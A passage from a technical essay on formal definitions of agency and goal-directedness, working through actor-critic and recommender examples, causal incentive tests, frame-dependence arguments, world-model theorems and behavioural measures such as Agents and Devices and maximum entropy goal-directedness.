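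The test labels A a decision and Y its utility, and treats S and R as chance variables. It doesn't label Y a decision, even though Q is missing, because W is missing too. Without W, Y no longer affects anything in the model, but its mechanism still adapts. Like the compass needle, Y therefore fails the condition that a decision should stop responding when it has no effects.

This graph is falsely reassuring. Its only path from the decision to the utility is A → Y, so the criterion for instrumental control incentives rules out any incentive to influence the state or the reward. Christiano's diagram had the same fault because a modeller had mislabelled the actor. Here, the algorithms produce the graph, and all the assumptions behind their correctness theorem hold. The theorem guarantees that the labels are correct for the chosen variables, but not that they reveal every incentive.

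| Variables in the model | Decisions | Utilities | Agents | Other mechanisms that adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, S, R, Q, Y, W | A, Q | Y, W | 2 | none |
| A, S, R, Q, Y | A, Q | R, Y | 1 | none |
| A, S, R, Y | A | Y | 1 | Ỹ |
| A, S, R | A | R | 1 | none |

Kenton and colleagues' condition for trusting an incentive analysis is that no mechanism of a non-decision variable has an incoming edge. The last column shows which models meet it. The model with A, S, R and Y fails because Ỹ has an incoming edge, while the model with only A, S and R passes. A reviewer can't check the condition from a game graph alone, because game graphs don't show mechanisms.

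### The recommender and its click predictor

Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a content recommender for predicted clicks. The click predictor serves as the critic, and the game graph has the same gap because it doesn't show how the predictor learns.

Suppose everyone clicks on 30% of apolitical posts. Users initially click on 20% of political posts, but those agitated by earlier political posts click on 60%. Engineers train the predictor on records of people who had already seen many political posts. If half of those people became agitated, the predictor learns a click rate of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40% for political posts, so the system recommends them. If only a tenth became agitated, the predicted rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24%, so the system recommends apolitical posts. Its policy therefore depends on how easily political posts agitate people.

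Everitt and colleagues had warned that the predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts. They suggested training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own. The estimate for political posts is then 0.2 no matter how easily people become agitated, and the system recommends apolitical posts. For this version, the game graph correctly shows that the system has no incentive to change opinions.

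Engineers can make the recommender safer by cutting the link between changing opinions and predicted clicks. They can't do the same for an actor-critic system, because the critic is useful only if its predictions follow the reward, so the remedy there is to choose better variables.

Kenton and colleagues give some advice on that choice, but no procedure for making it. Variables should represent things that an agent might use or value. The experimenter should know how to measure and set each variable and its mechanism. The possible values of a variable should cover every case without overlapping. No variable's value should logically rule out another's, as a temperature in Celsius rules out most temperatures in Fahrenheit. They add that the level of detail may affect whether the test finds any agents. The misleading list of A, S, R and Y satisfies all this advice, so a modeller who follows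 the advice still needs to check the mechanisms.

### The argument that agency is always relative

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes the dependence on variables part of a broader argument that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, which is a set of prior choices about what to count. The paper divides a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) into four conditions and argues that each depends on a choice. An agent must have a boundary separating it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt its behaviour to pursue them.

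Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or part of the world. The boundary of a program that uses a neural network could likewise enclose the whole network or only its last few layers. In the actor-critic system, a boundary around the actor makes the critic part of the environment, while a boundary around both leaves only the state and the reward outside. They acknowledge that the boundary condition may seem different from the others, because moving the boundary picks out a different system, so they argue for the other three separately.

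A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. Abel and colleagues argue that this distinction also depends on a frame. They point out that Kenton and colleagues concede that the result of the causal test depends on the variables in the model. The models in the table above support Abel and colleagues on this point.

Goals raise a different problem, because every behaviour fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C can count as pursuing that temperature. An observer therefore needs another principle to decide which goals are meaningful, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help with prediction. Experiments can narrow the choice, as the false table did for the actor, but no experiment can rule out a constant utility.

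The argument about adaptation depends on what counts as a change. Suppose an actor takes action 1 when it sees a red light and action 0 when it sees a green one. Its action changes with the light, but its policy stays the same. The actor is adaptive if we count changes of action, but not if we count only changes of policy, as the causal test does.

These arguments make a good case that the question "is this an agent?" is incomplete until someone specifies the system and the standard. They don't show that the answer is then a matter of opinion. An object's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but it has a definite value within a given frame. Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary. They don't formally define a frame or prove their claim, and they leave open which principles for choosing frames are defensible. If one of those principles is defensible, the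 choice isn't arbitrary. Their view implies that the actor-critic system can be one agent in one frame and two in another, and that no count is correct without a frame.

### Doubts about measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, rather than revealing an objective property of the system.

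One of their reasons is that a goal can always be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Telling these goals apart takes further experiments, and more detailed goals take more of them. In the actor-critic system, swapping the rewards was enough to distinguish pursuing reward from pursuing state 1. No experiment could distinguish the goal of getting reward from the goal of avoiding runs without reward, because both lead to the same action in every environment. That ambiguity doesn't make predictions worse, but goals that differ only in untested environments are more of a problem.

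Rajcic and Søgaard also object to modelling everything except one agent as a fixed environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's. Game theory can represent this, but it requires further assumptions about what the mice know and how they reason, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. The actor and critic depend on each other in the same way, though their problem is small enough to solve by hand.

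Looking inside the system for its goal brings other difficulties. Two networks can pursue the same goal with very different weights. A goal can also depend on something outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching for anything yellow. The actor is a clear case, because it compares two numbers and nothing in the comparison refers to reward. The numbers are about reward only because the critic's training matched them to reward.

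Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers, called probes, to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Both linear and non-linear probes did no better than chance, and the researchers concluded that networks don't encode goals directly. This is weak evidence for such a general claim. The probes may just have been bad at reading raw weights, as the researchers acknowledge, and classifying data points is very different from pursuing a goal.

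They recommend placing AI systems in realistic simulations and observing how their behaviour develops, without first deciding what goals the systems have. They don't reject the existing measures, as long as researchers state the assumptions behind them. Their view implies that the one-agent model may fit the actor-critic pair very well, but that there is no further fact about whether the pair really wants reward.

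### Agency as a fact about internal mechanism

Other researchers want a definition that doesn't depend on the observer. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that the view of Abel and colleagues makes agency a property of a perspective instead of the system itself. They propose looking at how a system processes information, and they distinguish three classes:

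- A Class I system reacts to its current input and has no memory.
- A Class II system has a memory, but a fixed rule determines how it uses its inputs and memory.
- A Class III system changes its own rule in response to its earlier activity.

If F is the rule that turns inputs into outputs and O is the output, the simplest Class III system follows

F_{t+1} = G(F_t, O_t)

where G determines how the rule changes after each step. Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, but not that all of them are.

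One study simulated a thermostat, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage it received earlier) and a modified memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity. Each received a repeating signal, and its output was plotted against its input. The thermostat's points fell on two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, which shows that it has memory. The modified memristor's loop drifted over time, which shows that the rule relating its input to its output was changing.

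While they are learning, the actor, the critic and the pair each meet the condition for Class III. The critic revises its table after seeing the reward, and the actor revises its policy when the table changes. The condition therefore allows either component or the pair to be an agent, but can't determine how many agents there are.

Classifying the critic still requires choosing a description. Suppose that after each run the critic moves the relevant entry in its table a tenth of the way towards the reward, so that an entry of 0.5 becomes 0.55 after a reward of 1. If the table is the critic's rule, the rule has changed and the critic belongs to Class III. But we could also call the table a memory and say that the rule is to look up an entry and then update it in this way. That rule never changes, so the critic belongs to Class II. The paper's own examples have a similar problem. Kagan and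 colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch the heating fully on or off, in Class II.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, set a higher standard for agency. They criticise accounts that model agents from the outside, including the one by Kenton and colleagues, arguing that predicting behaviour isn't the same as explaining what causes it. They distinguish four levels of agency, in which a system pursues a goal, switches between goals, generates new goals or, at the highest level, determines its own actions.

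In Ohmura and colleagues' model of the highest level, a system has a lower level of physical quantities, such as the strengths of connections in a neural network, and a higher level that sets equations for the lower level to satisfy. Suppose one network doubles a number and another adds 1. Starting from 3, doubling first gives 7 and adding first gives 8. If the current equation requires the order not to matter, the difference of 1 is an error, and the lower level adjusts the networks to remove it. A separate law at the higher level can later replace this equation. Ohmura and colleagues identify the agent with that law. They argue that without this law, the higher level accompanies the physical process but causes nothing.

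By this standard, the actor-critic system contains no self-determining agent. The critic reduces an error, the gap between its prediction and the reward, but nothing in the system replaces that target. The actor's target is also fixed. The pair reaches at most the lowest level, goal-directedness.

This account also relies on a choice of variables. In a computer, the current equation and the law that changes it would have to be stored somewhere in memory. The law is independent of the lower level only because the model excludes that memory from the lower level. If we included it, a single set of physical rules would describe everything the system does.

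### Comparing descriptions by what they predict

Even if every account depends on a description, the work of Jørgensen and colleagues suggests that not every description will do. They judge a description by whether it correctly predicts the results of interventions. The table compares four descriptions of the actor-critic system by the action each predicts.

| Change | Actual action | Two agents | One agent seeking reward | One agent seeking state 1 | One agent with constant utility |
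|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | either |
| Swap the state's probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | either |
| Swap the rewards of the two states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | either |
| Impose the false table (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | either |

The two-agent description gets all four right, and the description of the system as a reward-seeking agent fails only when someone tampers with the critic. The constant utility is still compatible with any behavior.

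This is a good answer to the objection that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Someone has to decide which interventions matter, but the system then determines which descriptions succeed. A reviewer worried about tampering should count two agents, while one agent is enough for someone who only wants to know how the pair will respond to a new environment. Abel and colleagues could accept this, since they suggest predictive power as one possible basis for choosing a frame. Rajcic and Søgaard could too, but they would add that the table measures the fit of four models.

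However, accurate prediction doesn't establish that a system contains any agents. A model that lists the equations for all six variables and their mechanisms, with no decisions or utilities marked, predicts everything that the two-agent model does. The agent descriptions are useful because they are more compact. If we know that the pair seeks reward, we can work out its response to an untried reward rule without listing that response in advance. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that such descriptions are also useful when the detailed model is too slow to run, or when the only way to learn its result is to make the change in the real world.

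## Is the agent the training process or the trained network?

A thermostat turns on the heater when a room is cold. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room instead. The thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently. The system made up of the thermostat and the process that created it would have adapted, so it is an agent on the causal definition.

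The same goes for most trained policies. Engineers usually freeze a policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before putting it to use. The actor in the one-step example, for instance, adapts to swapped probabilities only if the swap is in place during training. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally isn't.

*Feedback is central to agency* contrasts a car that follows a fixed list of turns with one that uses sensors to steer around traffic. It groups a thermostat, which responds to the temperature, with the second car, because a fixed rule from sensor readings to actions can form a feedback loop with the world. The causal definition is stricter because it requires the rule itself to change when the rule's effects change.

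### The case for including the creation process

A simple thermostat contains nothing that refers to comfort. Its rule suits the room because somebody chose the rule for its effects, and any explanation of why the rule works has to mention that choice. Kenton and colleagues regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them, though they admit that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient.

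Whether we treat the training process or the trained network as the agent can also matter in practice. Imagine a content recommender that engineers retrain every week on users' clicks. This week's network is frozen, so a reviewer who tests it alone will find that its policy doesn't respond to a change in how content affects people's opinions. Over several months, though, retraining may adapt the policy to that change. The reviewer would need to test the weekly retraining cycle to detect this.

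In his critique of Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov objected that most readers think of an agent as a physical system. Some philosophical schemes treat a process as an object extended through time, but he thought most people would find it strange to call "a system with its creation process" an agent. He also pointed out that a "learnt policy" could mean an abstract description of behaviour or a copy of that description on a disk, and neither seems like an agent. He would reserve the word for the physical thing that acts on the policy.

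I think a more serious difficulty is that the creation process lets in too much.

Suppose a mason cuts a rock to fit a pipe. The mason would have cut a larger rock for a wider pipe, so the rock and the mason together pass the test, just as the thermostat and its designers do. But only the mason adapts, and once the mason leaves, nothing in the pipe will respond to a change.

It is also unclear where the creation process ends. In the discussion below the summary by Kenton and colleagues, Tom Everitt traced a spinal reflex back to a decision by evolution, since humans would have evolved other reflexes under other conditions. He said the same of an ant that fights for its queen. He suggested a separate category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves instead of inheriting their agency from evolution, design or training. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without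 evolving again, but the ant probably doesn't. This distinction answers much of the objection, though Everitt called his thoughts on it half-developed.

Another way to draw the line is by time. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, compare a person who puts on a coat with a species that grows warmer fur over many generations. They borrow Daniel Dennett's scale, which distinguishes creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They suggest measuring how fast a system adapts by varying how long mechanism interventions last. On this approach, the recommender adapts over months but not within a day, and we need not decide once and for all whether it is an agent.

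### Deriving the agent from its learning

Kenton and colleagues' bandit example hinted at how a history of learning becomes an arrow from the reward rule to the policy. Ånestrand's master's thesis, *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (2024), develops this into a general method. The method starts with a model of the whole learning process, in which every time step has its own actions, rewards and policy. Update edges show how the events of one step change the policy in the next.

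From this model, the thesis derives a temporally abstracted model, which describes the system after learning has settled. In it, a single arrow from the reward rule to the policy stands for the combined effect of many small updates. Ånestrand notes that the abstracted model doesn't describe the system at any particular moment, and calls it "logical by nature".

The method mainly requires that the learned rules have stopped changing and that the other variables have a stationary distribution, meaning that their probabilities stay the same from one step to the next. The variables' values can still vary. For example, if a hidden variable cycles through three values, an agent that can't see it does best to treat each value as having probability one third.

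Ånestrand supports the first requirement with the example of a person who keeps changing their mind. Such a person isn't pursuing one goal over time, so a model that assigns them one will predict their behavior badly. On this view, a system is less of an agent if its policy changes too quickly, and not an agent at all if its policy never adapts. Real learning programs rarely stop changing completely, but Ånestrand suggests that the model can still be useful when the changes are small.

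Settling isn't sufficient for agency, because a rule can settle on a value that serves no purpose. One learner can also settle while another keeps changing. Ånestrand would then model the one still changing as part of the other's environment, so the same starting state can lead to different numbers of agents. If an actor and critic cycle forever in response to each other, as they do with a default entry of 0.9, this method can never describe either as an agent.

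### The error that trains both components

Ånestrand applies the method to a standard actor-critic algorithm. Its critic estimates the value v(S) of a state S instead of storing a prediction for each action. After the actor takes action A, the system receives reward R and enters a new state S′. It then calculates the error

δ = R + γv(S′) − v(S)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If δ is positive, things went better than the critic predicted. The algorithm uses δ to adjust the critic's parameters w and the actor's parameters θ:

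w ← w + α₁ δ ∇v(S)

θ ← θ + α₂ I δ ∇ln π(A|S)

Here α₁ and α₂ are step sizes, and I starts at 1 and is multiplied by γ at each step. Moving w along ∇v(S) raises the estimate for S, and moving θ along ∇ln π(A|S) makes action A more likely. A positive error therefore raises the critic's estimate and makes the action more likely, while a negative error does the opposite.

In the one-step example, the run ends after one action, so v(S′) is 0 and the error δ is R − v(S). Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.5 and the actor picks each action half the time. The actor takes action 1 and gets a reward of 1, so δ = 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the critic's estimate rises to 0.55. Suppose also that the actor's probability of taking action 1 is 1/(1 + e^−θ), with θ starting at 0. With a step size of 1, θ rises to 0.25 and the probability rises to about 0.56.

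When the critic's estimate is 0.5, the average error is 0.3 for action 1 and −0.3 for action 0, so the actor shifts towards action 1. The critic's estimate then rises towards 0.8. At 0.8, the average error is 0 for action 1 and −0.6 for action 0, and neither component tends to change further.

Ånestrand interprets this as a system where the actor chooses its action to maximise δ and the critic chooses its estimate to minimise the absolute value of δ. The diagram in the thesis marks δ as a utility of both. This is right for a single update, which moves the critic's estimate in the direction that shrinks the error. Over many runs, however, the estimate settles at 0.8, which minimises the squared error, rather than 1, which would minimise the absolute error. The critic's utility is therefore closer to −δ², as it was in the version with a table.

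Sharing a utility variable also causes a problem for Algorithm 2, which would assign both decisions to one agent even though the actor and critic have different objectives for δ. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this by treating utilities as functions of variables, so the actor can have the utility δ and the critic −δ².

This actor also differs from the earlier one in that its utility includes the actual reward, so it can respond to the environment even when the critic is frozen. If the critic's estimate stays at 0.5 and the state's probabilities swap, the average error becomes 0.3 for action 0 and −0.3 for action 1, and the actor switches to action 0. In the thesis, arrows therefore run from every other mechanism to both the policy and the value function. The bad equilibrium also disappears in theory. If the actor always takes action 0 under the original probabilities, the critic's estimate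 is 0.2, and switching to action 1 would bring an average error of 0.6, but in practice an actor that never tries action 1 won't find this out.

At the end of the example, Ånestrand remarks that keeping only the action, the state and the reward also gives something that adapts towards a goal, but that the reward rule then influences the policy only through training. The thesis notes this as an interesting interaction between two ways agency can emerge, through training and through abstraction, but doesn't pursue it. Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that agency can emerge through abstraction if the critic stays accurate after every change to the environment. A learned critic has to keep training to meet this condition.

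### Four deployed systems

Kenton and colleagues discuss frozen policies only in general terms. The verdicts below are inferred from their definition, assuming no retraining.

| Deployed system | What happens when its actions have new effects | Agent on the causal definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | It follows the same rule | No |
| Frozen policy and frozen critic | The critic gives the same scores, so the pair makes the same choice | No |
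| Planner with a learned value function | It may find a new plan if its model of the world is up to date | Yes, if the search can overcome outdated estimates |
| Language model told of the change in its prompt | It may choose differently | Depends on whether the prompt counts as an input or as a way of learning about the change |

Adding a critic to a frozen policy can improve its choices, for example by picking the action with the highest predicted reward from several the policy proposes. But if the critic learned reward probabilities of 0.2 for action 0 and 0.8 for action 1, it will still favour action 1 after the probabilities swap. Jørgensen and colleagues' result supports the same conclusion, since it shows that, under its conditions, parts whose rules never change can't form a non-trivial agent.

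Unlike the frozen policy, a planner works out the consequences of its actions when it needs them. Given a model with the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, it takes action 1. Given an updated model with the probabilities swapped, it takes action 0, even though no weight has changed. If nobody updates the model and the planner can't do so itself, it is no more adaptive than the frozen policy.

The language model is the hardest case. Suppose its prompt gives the probabilities for each action, and the model switches to action 0 when the prompt swaps them. If we treat the prompt as an ordinary variable, the model follows one fixed rule from prompts to actions, like an actor that responds to a red or green light. If we leave the prompt out of the variables and treat it as the way the model learns about its environment, the policy has changed. Ånestrand raises the same puzzle about human memory, since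 acting on something you have just learned may mean that your policy has changed or that it always included how to use your memory.

An experimenter can still rule out some simple explanations. A model that chooses for the sake of the outcome should stop responding to the other changes once it is told that its choice no longer affects anything, as the definition of a terminal edge requires. A model that has merely learned to answer "0" whenever a prompt describes a swap would keep answering "0". The experimenter should also change the environment without mentioning it, because a model that responds only to the description will keep following that description after it becomes false.

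### Adaptation without retraining

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) tested a planner of this kind in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*. AlphaZero, originally a game-playing program, combines a search through possible futures with a neural network that outputs a policy, which suggests actions, and a value estimate. The researchers trained the network on a small maze, froze it, and then changed the maze. The search could simulate the new maze accurately.

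The maze was an 8 × 8 grid with two horizontal walls, each with a hole at one end. In one version the first hole was on the left and the second on the right, and another version reversed them. A network trained on one version therefore made exactly the wrong predictions about the other.

At each step of its search, AlphaZero gives every action a score

Q + Cp√N/(1 + n)

where Q is the average value found so far, p is the probability that the network's policy gives to the action, N is the number of visits to the current position in the search, n is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and C sets how much the search explores. Suppose C is 1 and the search has made 16 visits, all along the old route, with an average value of 0.5. If the policy gives the old route a probability of 0.95, its score is 0.5 + 0.95 × 4/17 = 0.72. An untried new route with a probability of 0.05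 scores 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, counting its unknown value as 0. The search goes on exploring the old route.

The value estimates also cause a problem when the simulated path runs into a wall that used to have a hole. The program stays where it is, and the network still rates that position highly. The only penalty for bumping into the wall is the delay. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, a reward delayed by ten bumps is still worth 60% of its value, so the search can waste most of its computation there.

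In the mazes with the holes reversed, standard AlphaZero did badly even with a relatively large search budget. Removing the network's policy from the formula helped in some of the other mazes, but not enough to match the researchers' own method. That method searched greedily, kept part of its search tree from one move to the next, and stopped any simulated path from returning to a position it had already visited. It solved both reversed mazes with a small budget, using the same kind of frozen network. Without the ban on returning, performance fell to around zero at every budget the researchers tried in that comparison.

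The mazes were small, with no randomness and nothing hidden, but the results show why testing the network alone can mislead. Two systems with the same frozen policy and value function, and the same accurate model of the world, can differ in how well they adapt because they search differently.

Networks can also adapt without an explicit search. In-context reinforcement learning trains a network on many tasks and gives it a record of its recent actions and rewards as input. The network can then improve at a new task over repeated attempts while its weights stay fixed. This is closer to the mouse's repeated trials than giving the network a written description of the change would be, because the network has to discover the new effects from experience. MacDermott and colleagues place language models at the top of Dennett's scale, among the systems that learn from others, because people can teach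 them some things in a prompt.

### What an adaptable system must have learned

A system that adapts without retraining must already know a lot about its environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a precise version of this claim. If an agent makes optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, anyone who knows its policy for each change can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its utility.

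For example, suppose an agent guesses whether a valve is open and scores 1 if it is right. The valve is naturally open 20% of the time, but the researcher doesn't know this. The researcher tells the agent that someone will force the valve open in a fraction m of cases and leave it alone otherwise. The chance that it is open is then m + (1 − m) × 0.2. The best guess changes from "closed" to "open" when this chance passes one half, at m = 0.375. The researcher can calculate the natural rate of 20% from the value of m at which the agent changes its guess. Similar experiments on several variables reveal how they affect one another.

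The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable in its environment, the researcher must know its utility function, and the best decision must depend on the environment. Even then, the result can fail for some finely tuned probabilities. The agent is told what has changed, which makes its task easier and therefore the conclusion stronger. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

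The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect utility by changing the environment, such as predictions. This excludes the one-step actor-critic system, whose action affects the reward through the state. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which, judging by its title, makes that extension.

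Whether we count the training process as part of the agent affects where the agent's causal knowledge can come from. Richens and Everitt focus mainly on agents that adapt without retraining, so the policy must already contain the knowledge. When a system adapts by retraining, some of the knowledge can come from new data, and they show that the causal model must then be recoverable from the original and new data together. For example, a thermostat's designers can learn about the rewired heater by trying it, so the old thermostat need not have contained that information.

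Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that can pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent must see the state fully. Its policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an input. A goal can have up to n steps, which the agent must complete in order, and the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − f times the best possible chance, where f is its failure rate.

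Under these assumptions, the policy determines the probability P of every transition from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − f)))

For P = 0.8 and a failure rate of 10%, the maximum error is about 0.19 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and about 0.06 if it can handle goals of 101 steps.

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two alternatives. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp with probability 0.8. The agent must commit either to getting at most k lights in ten presses or to getting more than k. For k = 7, the best choice is "more than 7", which succeeds with probability 0.68. For k = 8, it is "at most 8", which succeeds with probability 0.62. The value of k at which a good agent switches therefore shows that the probability is around 0.8.

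Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to the conditions in its title.

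Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. For example, when the one-step actor chooses action 1, we can infer that action 1 is at least as good as action 0, but not whether the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8 or 0.1 and 0.3.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether an agent uses its model to plan. Because it assumes a fixed environment, a frozen policy can satisfy every assumption and still fail the causal test. Such a policy could pursue thousands of different goals, contain an accurate model of the world it trained in, and keep relying on that model after the world had changed. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, since a new environment can require knowing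 which of two simultaneous variables affects the other.

### Critics in language-model training

Whether a deployed language model has a critic depends on how its developers trained it and how they run it. Several common training methods have the model write answers and reward the good ones. The reward may come from a separate network trained on people's judgements, called a reward model, or from a program that checks the answer. Neither is a critic in the sense used here, because each supplies the reward instead of predicting it.

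Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, normally uses a critic. While the language model writes, the critic estimates how much reward the finished answer will receive. Training then raises the probability of choices that led to better results than the critic estimated, much as the one-step algorithm does using δ.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the critic's estimate with an average. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average reward. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so training makes the first and last answers more likely and the other two less likely. Many developers of open models have adopted GRPO because it does not require training a separate critic network. Direct preference optimisation, which also has no critic, trains the model on pairs of answers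 in which people preferred one to the other.

After PPO training, developers usually discard the critic because the language model can generate text without it. Some researchers have kept it and used it to guide the choice of words, which makes the system more like AlphaZero, where the value estimate remains part of every decision. Without the critic, only the policy remains, and any adapting the deployed model does has to come from its frozen weights and the text in its context.

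## Can agency and goals be measured from behaviour alone?

The causal test can require an experimenter to retrain a system many times. It takes less work to watch what the system does and measure how well a goal explains its behaviour. This approach gives a graded answer instead of a yes or no, and it can count a frozen policy as goal-directed even though the policy never adapts.

### Agents and devices

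*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) begins with Daniel Dennett's observation that we can explain a system either by its mechanics or by its goals. The paper calls a system a device if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it optimises. Physics predicts a falling stone's path better than supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground, which wouldn't explain why the path is a parabola. The goal description works better for a network trained to play Go. Its mechanical description is a long list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, even if the network only reacts to the board and never plans ahead.

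To compare the two kinds of description, the method calculates how probable each one makes an observed trajectory. Let M_g be the probability averaged over many possible agents, and M_d the probability averaged over many possible devices. If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | trajectory) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object that moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four balloons. Each balloon is a possible goal. An agent steps along a shortest path to its balloon except when it makes a mistake, and M_g averages over all error rates from 0 to 1. A device's next move depends only on its context, which is its last move and what is in the square ahead. Each context has its own probabilities for the next move, and M_d averages over all possible values of these probabilities.

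Suppose the object is in the middle of an open room with a balloon in each corner, and it cycles through up, right, down and left three times. A device can do this with four rules, such as "after up, go right", each used three times. The average probability of making the same move n times in one context is 6/((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)), which is 1/20 for n = 3. M_d is therefore (1/20)⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶.

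For an agent, whichever balloon is the goal, two of the four directions lead towards it, so only six of the 12 moves are good ones. This gives

M_g = (1/2)¹² × 1/13 × 1/924 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸

The factor (1/2)¹² is there because each move is one of two equally good or two equally bad options. The other factors come from averaging over error rates, and 924 is the number of ways to place six good moves among 12. The probability that the object is an agent is about 0.3%.

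Now suppose the object follows a winding corridor to the red balloon, going four squares right, four up and four right, and at each step only one move lies on a shortest path. M_g is at least 1/4 × 1/13, or 0.019, where 1/4 is the initial probability that red is the goal. A device needs separate rules for the open stretches, the corners and the balloon, so M_d is about 10⁻⁵. The probability that the object is an agent is now above 99.9%.

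The table shows results from the original experiments. The numbers are negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
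| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device (92%) |

These verdicts depend on which agents the observer includes. The object that switched goals counts as an agent only because the observer included agents that can switch goals. Without them, the agent figure is 92.1 and the object counts as a device. Similarly, someone might say the object in the second row wants to avoid walls, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the experiment didn't test it.

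Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version that covers every device a computer could simulate and gives shorter programs more weight. This creates a problem because a program that takes any goal and works out the best actions is itself a device. Describing an agent as a device instead of by its goal therefore adds at most the fixed length of that program to the description, however complicated the agent's behaviour is. The researchers suggest also penalising long-running programs, which greatly weakens this effect.

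### Few actions and lucky rocks

Kenton and colleagues find two faults in this approach. One is that it fails when a system has very few possible behaviours, because every policy then already has a very short description that a goal can't shorten further.

For example, suppose we watch the one-step actor take action 1 in each of T runs. It has two actions and only one context, so the average probability of this behaviour is 1/(T + 1) under both the device description and the description of an agent that seeks reward with an unknown error rate. The probability that the actor is an agent therefore stays at 50%, however many runs we watch.

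The other fault is that the method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it can wrongly classify an accidentally optimal system, such as the rock in the pipe, as an agent. Watching what happens in a wider pipe could expose the error, but someone would have to widen the pipe, so the method would no longer rely on observation alone.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also builds on Dennett, but compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing instead of with devices. Its measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

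To calculate it for a utility function U, we consider every level of average utility that a system could reach. For each level, we take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other respect. These policies represent what we would expect from systems that pursue U with different amounts of skill, without assuming anything else about them. MEG is the predictive advantage of the best of these policies over a uniform guess:

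MEG_U(π) = max E[log π*(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n)]

Here π is the system's actual policy, π* ranges over the maximum entropy policies, D is the decision and n is the number of options. We average over the system's actual behaviour and, if it makes several decisions, add up their terms. For a single decision, π* picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility), where β represents skill. When β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1.

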